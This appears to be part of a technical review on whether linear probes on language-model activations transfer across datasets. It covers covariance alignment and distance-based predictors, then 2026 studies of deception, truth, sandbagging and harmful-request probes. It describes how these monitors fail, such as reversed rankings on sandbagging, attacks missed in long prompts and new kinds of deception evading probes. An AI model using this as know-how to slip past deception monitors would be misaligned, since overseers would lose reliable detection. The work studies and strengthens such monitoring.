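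In the two-feature example, CORAL multiplies the second source feature by 5. The label doesn't depend on that feature, so stretching it does no harm, and the stretching makes its weight easier to estimate. With n training examples and noise variance 1, the expected target excess falls from 26/n to 2/n.

Now suppose that the second feature has a true weight of 0.5 on both source and target. After the stretch, its best weight on the source is only 0.1. Using that weight on the target adds an error of (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16, however much training data there is. Matching covariances still reduces estimation noise, so CORAL's expected excess is 0.16 + 2/n, compared with 26/n for ordinary training. CORAL is therefore better below 150 examples and worse above.

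A worse problem is that the covariances do not determine the map. The condition is A C_S Aᵀ = C_T, and every matrix of the form

A = C_T^(1/2) Q C_S^(−1/2)

satisfies it, provided that Q is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or a reflection. CORAL sets Q to the identity matrix. For 4,096 features, Q has about 8.4 million free parameters, and the two covariances fix none of them.

Suppose there are two features and two balanced classes. On the source, the class means are (0.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0). The first feature has variance 0.19 within each class and the second has variance 1, so the total covariance is the identity matrix. The target is the same distribution rotated by an angle θ. Its mean is still zero and its covariance is still the identity matrix, so CORAL changes nothing, ρ is 1 and the discrepancy is 0. If the classes are Gaussian, the error rate of the source probe (1, 0) with a threshold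 of 0 is:

| Rotation θ | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2% |
| 60° | 31% |
| 90° | 50% |
| 180° | 98% |

At 180 degrees, the two classes have swapped places and the target activations have the same distribution as the source activations. Matching higher moments would therefore not help either, which is consistent with the impossibility results for learning without target labels.

A rotation of all activations is unlikely when the model stays the same, but the covariances can also match when the label follows a different direction on the target. This happens, for example, when a probe has learned how probable a statement is and the target contains negated statements. The error depends on how far the label's direction has moved, regardless of changes in the other directions.

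### Predicting accuracy from the Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises the change in means and covariances in a single number:

‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + tr(C_S + C_T − 2(C_S^(1/2) C_T C_S^(1/2))^(1/2)).

It equals the smallest average squared distance that a linear map with an offset can move the source activations while giving them the target's mean and covariance. For Gaussian distributions, it is also the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared distance over all ways of turning one distribution into the other.

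Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used this distance to predict a fixed image classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled test set. They made many altered copies of a labelled dataset, for example by changing backgrounds and colours, and measured the Fréchet distance and the classifier's accuracy for each copy. They then fitted a regression to these pairs and used it to predict accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset from its distance.

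This method addresses the second question, how well an existing classifier will do unchanged. Its labels come from the altered copies, so it relies on the new shift resembling the alterations. Image edits usually preserve what a picture shows, so the regression is fitted without examples of a change in the labelling rule. In the rotation example, the Fréchet distance is 0 at every angle, so the method would predict the same accuracy whether the classifier's error rate was 2% or 98%.

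The distance can also be large when a probe's error rates have not changed. If a feature's mean moves by 10 and nothing else changes, the distance is 100, whether the probe gives that feature a weight of 0.1 or ignores it. In the one-feature monitoring example, going from balanced classes to 1% attacks produces a distance of about 1.1, although the error rates at the old threshold stay the same. A developer trying the method on language-model probes would at least have to fit a separate regression for each probe and include changes in class proportions among the altered copies.

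### Divergences between tasks

One might hope to do better by comparing the joint distributions of features and labels. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, prove that such divergences need not track transfer. In their setting, the features have the same distribution on source and target. The source labels are f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the target labels are g(x) plus noise of the same variance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two joint distributions is then

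E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / (2σ²).

If g = −αf with α > 0, the divergence grows without limit as α increases. But retraining the output weights on target labels only requires multiplying them by −α, so the features suit the target exactly as well as the source. Features can therefore transfer perfectly even when the divergence is large.

The theorem also makes this claim for the Dudley metric, a distance based on bounded smooth functions, but the claim is false there because the Dudley metric never exceeds 2. The claim holds for the Wasserstein-1 distance because the average size of the target labels grows with α.

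For the old probe, by contrast, the KL divergence does measure excess error when f and g are linear. E[(f(x) − g(x))²] is then the squared gap between the best probes, G², which is the excess error of using the best source probe unchanged. The KL divergence is G²/(2σ²), so it is proportional to that error for fixed σ². Like MCS, it requires target labels.

Tahir and colleagues also analyse networks made entirely of linear layers, where the difference between the two questions is easy to calculate. Pre-training leaves such a network with a single useful feature, the source rule itself. Let the source and target weight vectors have length 1 and lie at an angle θ, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. After retraining the output weight on n target examples, the expected error is

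sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

Keeping the old output weight gives an error of 2 − 2cos θ. At θ = 60°, with unlimited target data, retraining the weight gives an error of 0.75, while keeping the old one gives 1. At θ = 180°, the errors are 0 and 4, respectively. In simulations of the same model, neither the KL divergence nor the Wasserstein-1 distance fell as the benefit of transfer over training from scratch rose.

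### Feature overlap and task complexity

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, proposes replacing divergences with two label-free measures. Feature overlap is the average share of a target activation's squared length that lies in the subspace of the leading source components, with enough components kept to explain 95% of the source variance. Task complexity is the entropy of the cluster sizes after dividing the target activations into as many clusters as there are labels.

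The test used BERT, an older language model, on six pairs of tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks. Gao trained the model on a source task, such as paraphrase detection or sentiment, and evaluated it on a target task without any target training, so the experiment tests the old classifier. The paper reports that overlap alone explained 71% of the variance in target error, complexity alone 63%, and the two together 83%. It reports 11% or less for each of three standard divergences, including 9% for the Wasserstein-2 distance.

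These percentages do not match the paper's data. Fitting lines to the six printed values gives 94% for overlap, 96% for complexity and 92% for the Wasserstein-2 distance, so the Wasserstein-2 distance did about as well as the proposed measures. Three of the complexity values are also impossible, because they exceed 1 for targets with two labels, and the entropy of two clusters is at most 1 bit (0.69 nats). Even without these problems, the experiment would be weak evidence, because it has only six pairs and uses a different error measure for one of the three targets.

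The paper also claims a bound on target error that contains the term 1 − overlap. The proof obtains the square root of this term and then replaces it with the term itself, which is invalid because the term is smaller than its square root for values between 0 and 1. With an overlap of 0.7, the square root is 0.55 and the replacement is 0.3. The bound also cannot hold in general. If the features are identical and the target has a single subtask, it reduces to the source error plus a term for sampling noise, a bound that fails when the target labels are reversed.

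One of the six pairs shows why label-free measures have this weakness. A sentiment classifier applied to paraphrase detection had an error rate of 28%. The features don't determine whether "positive" should mean "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase", and the opposite choice would have given an error rate of 72% with the same overlap and complexity.

### Comparing errors instead of activations

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) compares tasks using a model's errors, which depend on the labels. For each example, the error vector e contains the predicted probability of each class, with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. Averaging eeᵀ over a task's examples gives the second-moment matrix of the errors. The error-covariance score is the cosine between two tasks' matrices, each flattened into a vector.

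To test the score, Sweeney trained an image network on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. He then froze the network and trained new linear classifiers on five target tasks of 50 classes each, whose overlap with the source classes ranged from none to all 50.

| Classes shared with the source | Error-covariance score | Accuracy gain from transfer | Accuracy of the new classifier |
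|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 41.8% | 60.8% |
| 74% | 0.63 | 35.8% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 31.1% | 51.4% |
| 24% | 0.20 | 30.2% | 51.3% |
| 0% | 0.00 | 27.8% | 49.5% |

Across the five tasks, the score correlated with the gain at 0.977, compared with 0.976 for LogME and 0.964 for LEEP. But Sweeney acknowledges that five points that rise together are not enough to tell good scores apart. Just counting the shared classes gives a correlation of 0.96. A measure of similarity between activations could not distinguish the tasks, because all five used the same network.

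This experiment retrained the classifier, so it doesn't test an old one. The score also can't distinguish between tasks for a two-class probe. The two entries of e always add up to zero, so all tasks have the same error matrix up to a constant factor, and the cosine is 1 for any pair. Sweeney's full method combines errors with activations by comparing the second moments of the gradients, which are the directions in which training would change the weights. The second moments still discard the sign of the gradients. If a classifier's weights are all zero, reversing the labels reverses every gradient but leaves the second moments unchanged.

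A larger experiment in the same paper tests the cosine between uncentred second-moment matrices of activations, M_S and M_T. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on one text domain at a time and measured how much this improved its predictions on other domains without training on them. Across 100 target domains, the activation cosine picked the best of 24 sources 46.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the combined score and 4.2% by chance. Similar second moments can therefore predict transfer between natural text domains well, probably because the relationship between a text and its next word changes little between domains.

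The guide fails when that rule changes. In a second experiment, every prompt ended with the same words and only the required answers differed, for example "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or "No" and "Yes" with the roles reversed. The activations before the answer were identical, so the activation cosine was the same for every pair and picked the best source 20% of the time, no better than chance. The error-covariance score, computed over the whole vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, picked the best source 72.2% of the time.

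### What each score needs and predicts

| Score | Data needed | What it predicts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-score | Labelled target activations | Performance of a new linear probe | For two classes and exact moments, the share of label variance that the best probe explains |
| LogME | Labelled target activations | Ranking of models after retraining | None on target error |
| NCE | Old classifier's decisions and target labels | Performance after relabelling the old outputs | Equals minus the lowest log-loss that relabelling can achieve |
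| CORAL | Labelled source and unlabelled target activations | Nothing directly; it produces a new probe | Covariances match, but target error has no limit |
| Fréchet distance with regression | Unlabelled target activations and labelled altered datasets | Accuracy of the old classifier | None |
| Feature overlap and task complexity | Unlabelled source and target activations | Error of the old classifier | None, since the published bound fails |
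| Error-covariance score | Model errors on labelled source and target data | Benefit of a source task for a target task | None on target error |
| Cosine of activation second moments | Unlabelled source and target activations | Benefit of a source domain for a target domain | None |
| KL divergence of features and labels | Joint distributions on source and target | Excess error of the best source probe, used unchanged | Exact for linear rules with equal Gaussian noise and identical feature distributions |

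## How transferred probes perform on language-model activations

A probe trained on one dataset of language-model activations may work almost perfectly when applied unchanged to another, or it may rank examples the wrong way round. Several studies from 2026 measured such transfers, mostly for probes that detect false or deceptive text. Transfer may fail because the source data don't single out a probe that works on both datasets, even though one exists, or because the best probes for the two datasets conflict. A poor score is consistent with either cause. Training further probes with labels from the target dataset can distinguish them, but only some of the studies did this.

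### Two causes of failure

A transferred probe can fail even when another probe works on both datasets. This happens when many probes fit the source about equally well and training returns one that doesn't work on the target. Suppose a truth probe uses two features. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +2 for statements that comply with the user's instructions and −2 for statements that violate them. On the source, true statements always comply and false ones never do, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 reproduce the labels exactly. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm are (0.2, 0.4). If true statements always violate the instructions on the target and false ones always comply, this probe gives true statements a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and false ones +0.6. Its AUROC is 0, although the probe (1, 0) is perfect on both datasets. A reversed ranking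 therefore doesn't prove that the two datasets need different probes.

In this example, the second-moment matrices reveal the risk of poor transfer without any target labels. The weight error, (−0.8, 0.4), produces a squared error of 0 on the source and 2.56 on the target, so ρ is infinite. The difference bound is 3.2.

The best probes for two datasets conflict when no single probe does well on both. In the earlier example of one feature with reversed labels, the best compromise is a weight of zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The two datasets have equal second-moment matrices in that example, so comparing the matrices does not reveal the conflict.

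Distinguishing these causes requires labelled examples from both datasets. Training a probe on the target shows whether a linear probe can predict the label from the target activations. If it can, one can train another probe on both datasets, weighted equally, and test it on held-out examples from each. If this joint probe does about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone, then one probe works for both, but the source data was not enough to identify it. If it does much worse on either dataset, the best probes for the two datasets conflict.

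For squared error, the cost of sharing one probe has an exact formula. Let d = w*_S − w*_T. With unlimited data, the joint probe's excess errors on source and target add up to

dᵀ(M_S⁻¹ + M_T⁻¹)⁻¹d.

Suppose the best source and target weights differ by 0.5 in a single direction, where the target has second moment 1, so the squared gap G² is 0.25. If the source also has second moment 1 in that direction, the joint probe's total excess is 0.125. If the source has second moment 0.04, the total is only about 0.01, because using the target's weight adds little excess on the source. A single probe can therefore still do well on both distributions when the gap between their best probes is large.

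If a joint probe performs well, one weight vector can work for both datasets. The model may still lack a single general concept of truth or deception, because with thousands of features the weight vector can be a sum of separate directions, one for each dataset. The probe may also perform poorly on a third dataset.

### Truth and lies in Llama-3.3-70B

Ying and colleagues ran the whole test on Llama-3.3-70B. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Two more datasets contain lies. In the sycophantic one, the model changes its answer to a science question after a user claiming expertise gives a different one. In the expectation-inverted one, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie.

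Within each dataset, held-out AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, probably because it had partly learned to treat true statements as lies.

The researchers then trained one probe on all domains together. On held-out examples from each domain, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. The domains therefore do not require conflicting probes, at least as measured by AUROC, which does not test whether one threshold would work for all of them. The training data from any single domain had not been enough to determine this shared probe. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, and the researchers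 warn that new kinds of deception may still evade broadly trained probes.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers erased the linear information about one kind of truth from the activations and retrained probes on the other domains. The new probes still classified their own training domains perfectly, but some now failed completely on domains other than the erased one, while still transferring well elsewhere. Two probes can therefore perform equally well on the source domain and very differently on a target. The probe shared across domains is also not unique. Training on all domains produced five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which classified every domain well.

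Further training of the model can also change how well probes transfer, even on the same text. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, which were further trained to act as assistants, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. In Qwen models, the alignment between probes dropped similarly only when the probes used stronger regularisation, so the size of this effect depends partly on how one trains the probe.

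### Choosing principal components

Restricting a probe to certain directions can greatly improve transfer, even with the same source examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained logistic probes at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The source was a role-play dataset in which the model has a reason to lie, with 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses. They tested the probes on three targets. In two, the model plays a trader who may conceal the use of inside information, either in a report or when asked directly. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

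| Target | Trained on role-play | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, direct question | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The figures are AUROCs. The target-trained probes used only the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. Those 100 directions therefore contain enough information to detect deception on every target, and the source-trained probe gives them the wrong weights.

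Yoo and Skapars next searched for a better subset of these components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, but always fitted the weights on role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC on held-out target examples rose to 0.929 for insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked as well as this search only on the easiest target, the direct question. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the source probe did no better than using all the activations.

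This search is weaker evidence for a shared probe than it may seem, because it uses the target labels to choose components. Suppose 28 uncorrelated components separate the sandbagging classes equally well, and role-play training gives them weights of equal size but random sign. A search that keeps the 14 components with the right signs retains 1/√2, or 71%, of the best probe's signal-to-noise ratio. If the best probe has an AUROC of 0.87, the selected probe would reach 0.79, even though role-play training provided no useful information. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the real improvement comes from this selection.

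A second selection method avoids the problem because it uses no target data. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, then had it describe the contrast and rate how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe on the 19 top-rated components raised AUROC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881. This is good evidence that the role-play data could yield a transferable probe that ordinary training had not produced. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

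The sandbagging results also suggest a partial conflict between the two datasets. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components that a sandbagging-trained probe weighted most and fitted the weights on role-play data, AUROC fell below 0.5. Some of the components that matter most for detecting sandbagging therefore seem to need different weights on the two datasets. Without a joint probe, it is unclear whether other components would make up for this.

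### Why two sandbagging results disagree

A test posted on a forum produced much worse results for the same transfer. Logistic probes trained on role-play in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters scored AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. The lowest was for Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which Yoo and Skapars report 0.606.

Both tests averaged activations over the response, but they differed in at least two ways. The forum test used a layer 27.5% of the way through each model (about layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), while Yoo and Skapars used layer 15. The responses or their grading also differed. The forum test used responses written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 84 honest and 203 deceptive for role-play, and 512 honest and 420 deceptive for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars dropped ambiguous responses and had 375 honest and 246 deceptive for sandbagging.

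The probes trained directly on sandbagging suggest that the data matter. Their AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 in the forum test, even for the smallest model, compared with 0.869 for Yoo and Skapars within their 100 components. A superficial cue may nearly reveal the label in the forum test's data. The sandbagging responses there are multiple-choice answers, while the role-play responses are free text. If the cue separates the classes almost perfectly, a role-play probe that gives it even modest weight can score far above or below 0.5, depending on what the cue happened to correlate with in the role-play data.

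All five models processed the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent experiments. Running both sets of responses at both layers would show whether the choice of responses or the choice of layer matters more. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse them requires target labels. The forum test did not include joint training either, so the low scores could come from an undetermined probe, as in the truth and compliance example, or from a conflict.

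### Training data that leave a feature out

The design of the training data sometimes shows which weight the data leave undetermined. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Each training pair combined the same true fact with two different instructions, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. The researchers cut off the last five words of the fact, and the probes read only the remaining words. The truth of the response therefore never varied in training.

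On 54 test examples of the same design, with identical answers in different scenarios, four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. On 742 role-play examples, with honest or deceptive answers to the same scenario, the best probe reached 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that scores fell because the datasets define deception differently. In terms of the ratio bound, a feature for false content would barely vary on the source data, so ρ would be large and training could not determine the feature's weight. They also note that an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.964 on the role-play data, so a larger model may represent the two kinds of deception more similarly.

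*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* goes further and repairs the training data. Its researchers tested eight published probes on cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, a user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. Seven of the eight probes usually ranked the wrong answers above the correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The researchers also adapted one probe to chats, and this version, trained on statements about cities and translations, scored 0.105.

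The researchers then trained a new probe on the same two topics and a third, chemical symbols. They added questions whose instructions required a wrong answer, so the true answer was no longer always the compliant one. The new probe's AUROC on the bracket test was 1.000, but that test closely resembles the added questions. A second, more informative test uses true and false answers under instructions to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. AUROC on this test rose from 0.885 to 0.976, although the training data included no such characters.

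This is strong evidence that a shared probe existed and that the original data had left it undetermined. The original data barely varied in the direction where truth and compliance differ. The added questions vary in that direction, which lowers ρ. But other such directions may have been missed. On Gemma 4 31B, a published probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests of this kind, but its AUROC on the characters' answers was 0.171.

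### Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how correct a model's answers were, under five degrees of distribution shift. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is based on how much average answer quality rises as one discards the answers with the lowest predicted correctness. It is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0 for a random one.

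The best probe under large shifts was a small nonlinear network trained on middle-layer activations. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its PRR was 0.63 on familiar data and 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets that included the same task. Under three larger shifts, it was between 0.26 and 0.35. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer requires no training and had a PRR of 0.57, higher than the probe's under any of these shifts. On long answers, the probe's PRR fell from 0.32 to at most 0.12.

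A comparison of linear probes supports the theory of estimation noise. The researchers used 1,800 training examples, fewer than the 4,096 entries in each Llama-3.1-8B activation vector. The figures below are averages over Llama and a Gemma model.

| Training method | PRR, familiar data | PRR, different task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain least squares | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Ridge regression | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Least squares on principal components | 0.50 | 0.16 |
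| Gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Plain least squares transferred worst, as expected with fewer examples than features. The other methods all transferred better, and each limits the weights in a different way along directions in which the training data barely vary. Since every method used the same training data, better weights could recover part of the performance lost in transfer, whatever the other causes of that loss.

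Stacey and colleagues also trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately. These probes still worked fairly well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. The paper concludes that the relationship between activations and correctness appears to change from one dataset to another, but the result is equally consistent with a single relationship that no one dataset fully determines. Training one probe on all the datasets together would help to decide between these explanations.

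One of their experiments does isolate a change in the labels. They trained a probe on long medical answers graded by a language model, then tested it on new answers to the same kind of question. Its PRR was 0.69 by the language model's grades but −0.08 by AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The activations were the same in both tests, so ρ was 1, the discrepancy was 0, and no statistic of the features could have revealed the failure. A probe trained on AlignScore had a PRR of 0.39 by AlignScore and 0.36 by the language model's grades, so the two measures are not complete opposites. But no probe in the experiment came close to the best result on both.

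### Longer prompts and new models

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the plain linear probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, mainly because it averages over tokens. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about a thousandth of the average. Another linear probe learned its weights in the same way but used the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. It missed only 1.73% of the attacks in long prompts, so the weights did respond to the harmful tokens. However, its false-alarm rate on ordinary long prompts was 13.55%, up from 0.5%.

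For averaged activations, the best weights for long prompts would need to be far larger than those for short prompts to produce scores of the same size. The best probes for the two lengths therefore differ in scale, even if their directions agree, and no single set of weights gives low squared error on both. A more flexible probe can avoid this conflict. Kramár and colleagues also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. After training on short prompts, such a probe missed 87.88% of long attacks. After training that included long prompts, it missed 1.34% of long attacks and 9.40% of short ones. One attention probe can therefore handle both lengths, but the short prompts alone were not enough to identify it.

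Changing the model can reduce a probe's performance less than changing the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* took probes for unsafe requests trained on four base models and applied them to eight successors that had received further training. The direction between the mean safe and mean unsafe activation rotated by 17 to 35 degrees from base model to successor, but the transferred probes' AUROC was only 0.006 to 0.033 below that of probes trained on the successors. Keeping the base model and switching to another collection of prompts lowered AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24. The angle was a poor guide to transfer, as was the ordinary cosine between probes.

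### Which cause each comparison supports

The table shows the test's results for the main failures. The single-probe column gives the result of one probe that did well on both datasets, if the researchers found one.

| Transfer | Trained on source | Trained on target | Single probe for both | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth to sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues | AUROC about 0.55 | Above 0.95 | About as good as the best separate probes | Shared probe undetermined |
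| Role-play to insider-trading reports, Yoo and Skapars | AUROC 0.706 | 0.936 | Not tested, but 0.881 without target data | Mostly undetermined |
| Role-play to sandbagging, Yoo and Skapars | AUROC 0.606 | 0.869 | Not tested | Open, with signs of conflict |
| Role-play to sandbagging, forum test | AUROC 0.157–0.273 | 0.99–1.00 | Not tested | Open |
| Statements to characters' answers, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | AUROC 0.885 | Not tested | 0.976 without target data | Shared probe undetermined |
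| Short to long prompts, attention probe, Kramár and colleagues | Misses 87.88% | Not tested separately | Misses 1.34% of long and 9.40% of short attacks | Shared probe undetermined |
| Model's grades to AlignScore, Stacey and colleagues | PRR −0.08 | 0.39 | None as good as the separate probes | Conflict |

Where researchers found a probe that works on both distributions, better source data or a better choice of directions could in principle have produced it. Conflicts between the distributions are harder to demonstrate, because a joint probe could also fail from too little data or a poor training method. Undetermined probes may therefore look more common than they are.

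### No measurements of ρ or the discrepancy

No study reviewed here computed ρ or the discrepancy for language-model probes and compared it with measured transfer. Ying and colleagues came closest to predicting transfer from a covariance matrix, but the Mahalanobis cosine similarity they used requires a probe trained on target labels.

Stacey and colleagues did use a related statistic that needs no labels. One of their methods relies less on the probe the further an example lies from the training data, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance. With exact matrices, the average squared distance of the target examples is

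tr(C_S⁻¹(C_T + δδᵀ)), where δ = μ_T − μ_S.

Apart from an extra 1 for the offset, this is the trace that determines the expected error of least squares. But the method uses only each distance's rank among the training distances, and the paper does not compare average distances with the loss in performance. Under the three larger shifts, the method's PRR on short answers from Llama was 0.57, the same as for the answer probability alone. In effect, the method detected the shift and stopped using the probe, without estimating how much worse the probe had become.

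The existing datasets are too small for a direct estimate of ρ. Yoo and Skapars had 231 role-play examples for 4,096 features, so an unregularised estimate would be infinite. Even within their 100 components, the formula for sampling error gives an estimated ρ of about 9 when there is no shift, and a true ratio would have to exceed about 3 to be detectable. Researchers could get a usable estimate by running the model on many more role-play texts, and they would not need to grade the responses.
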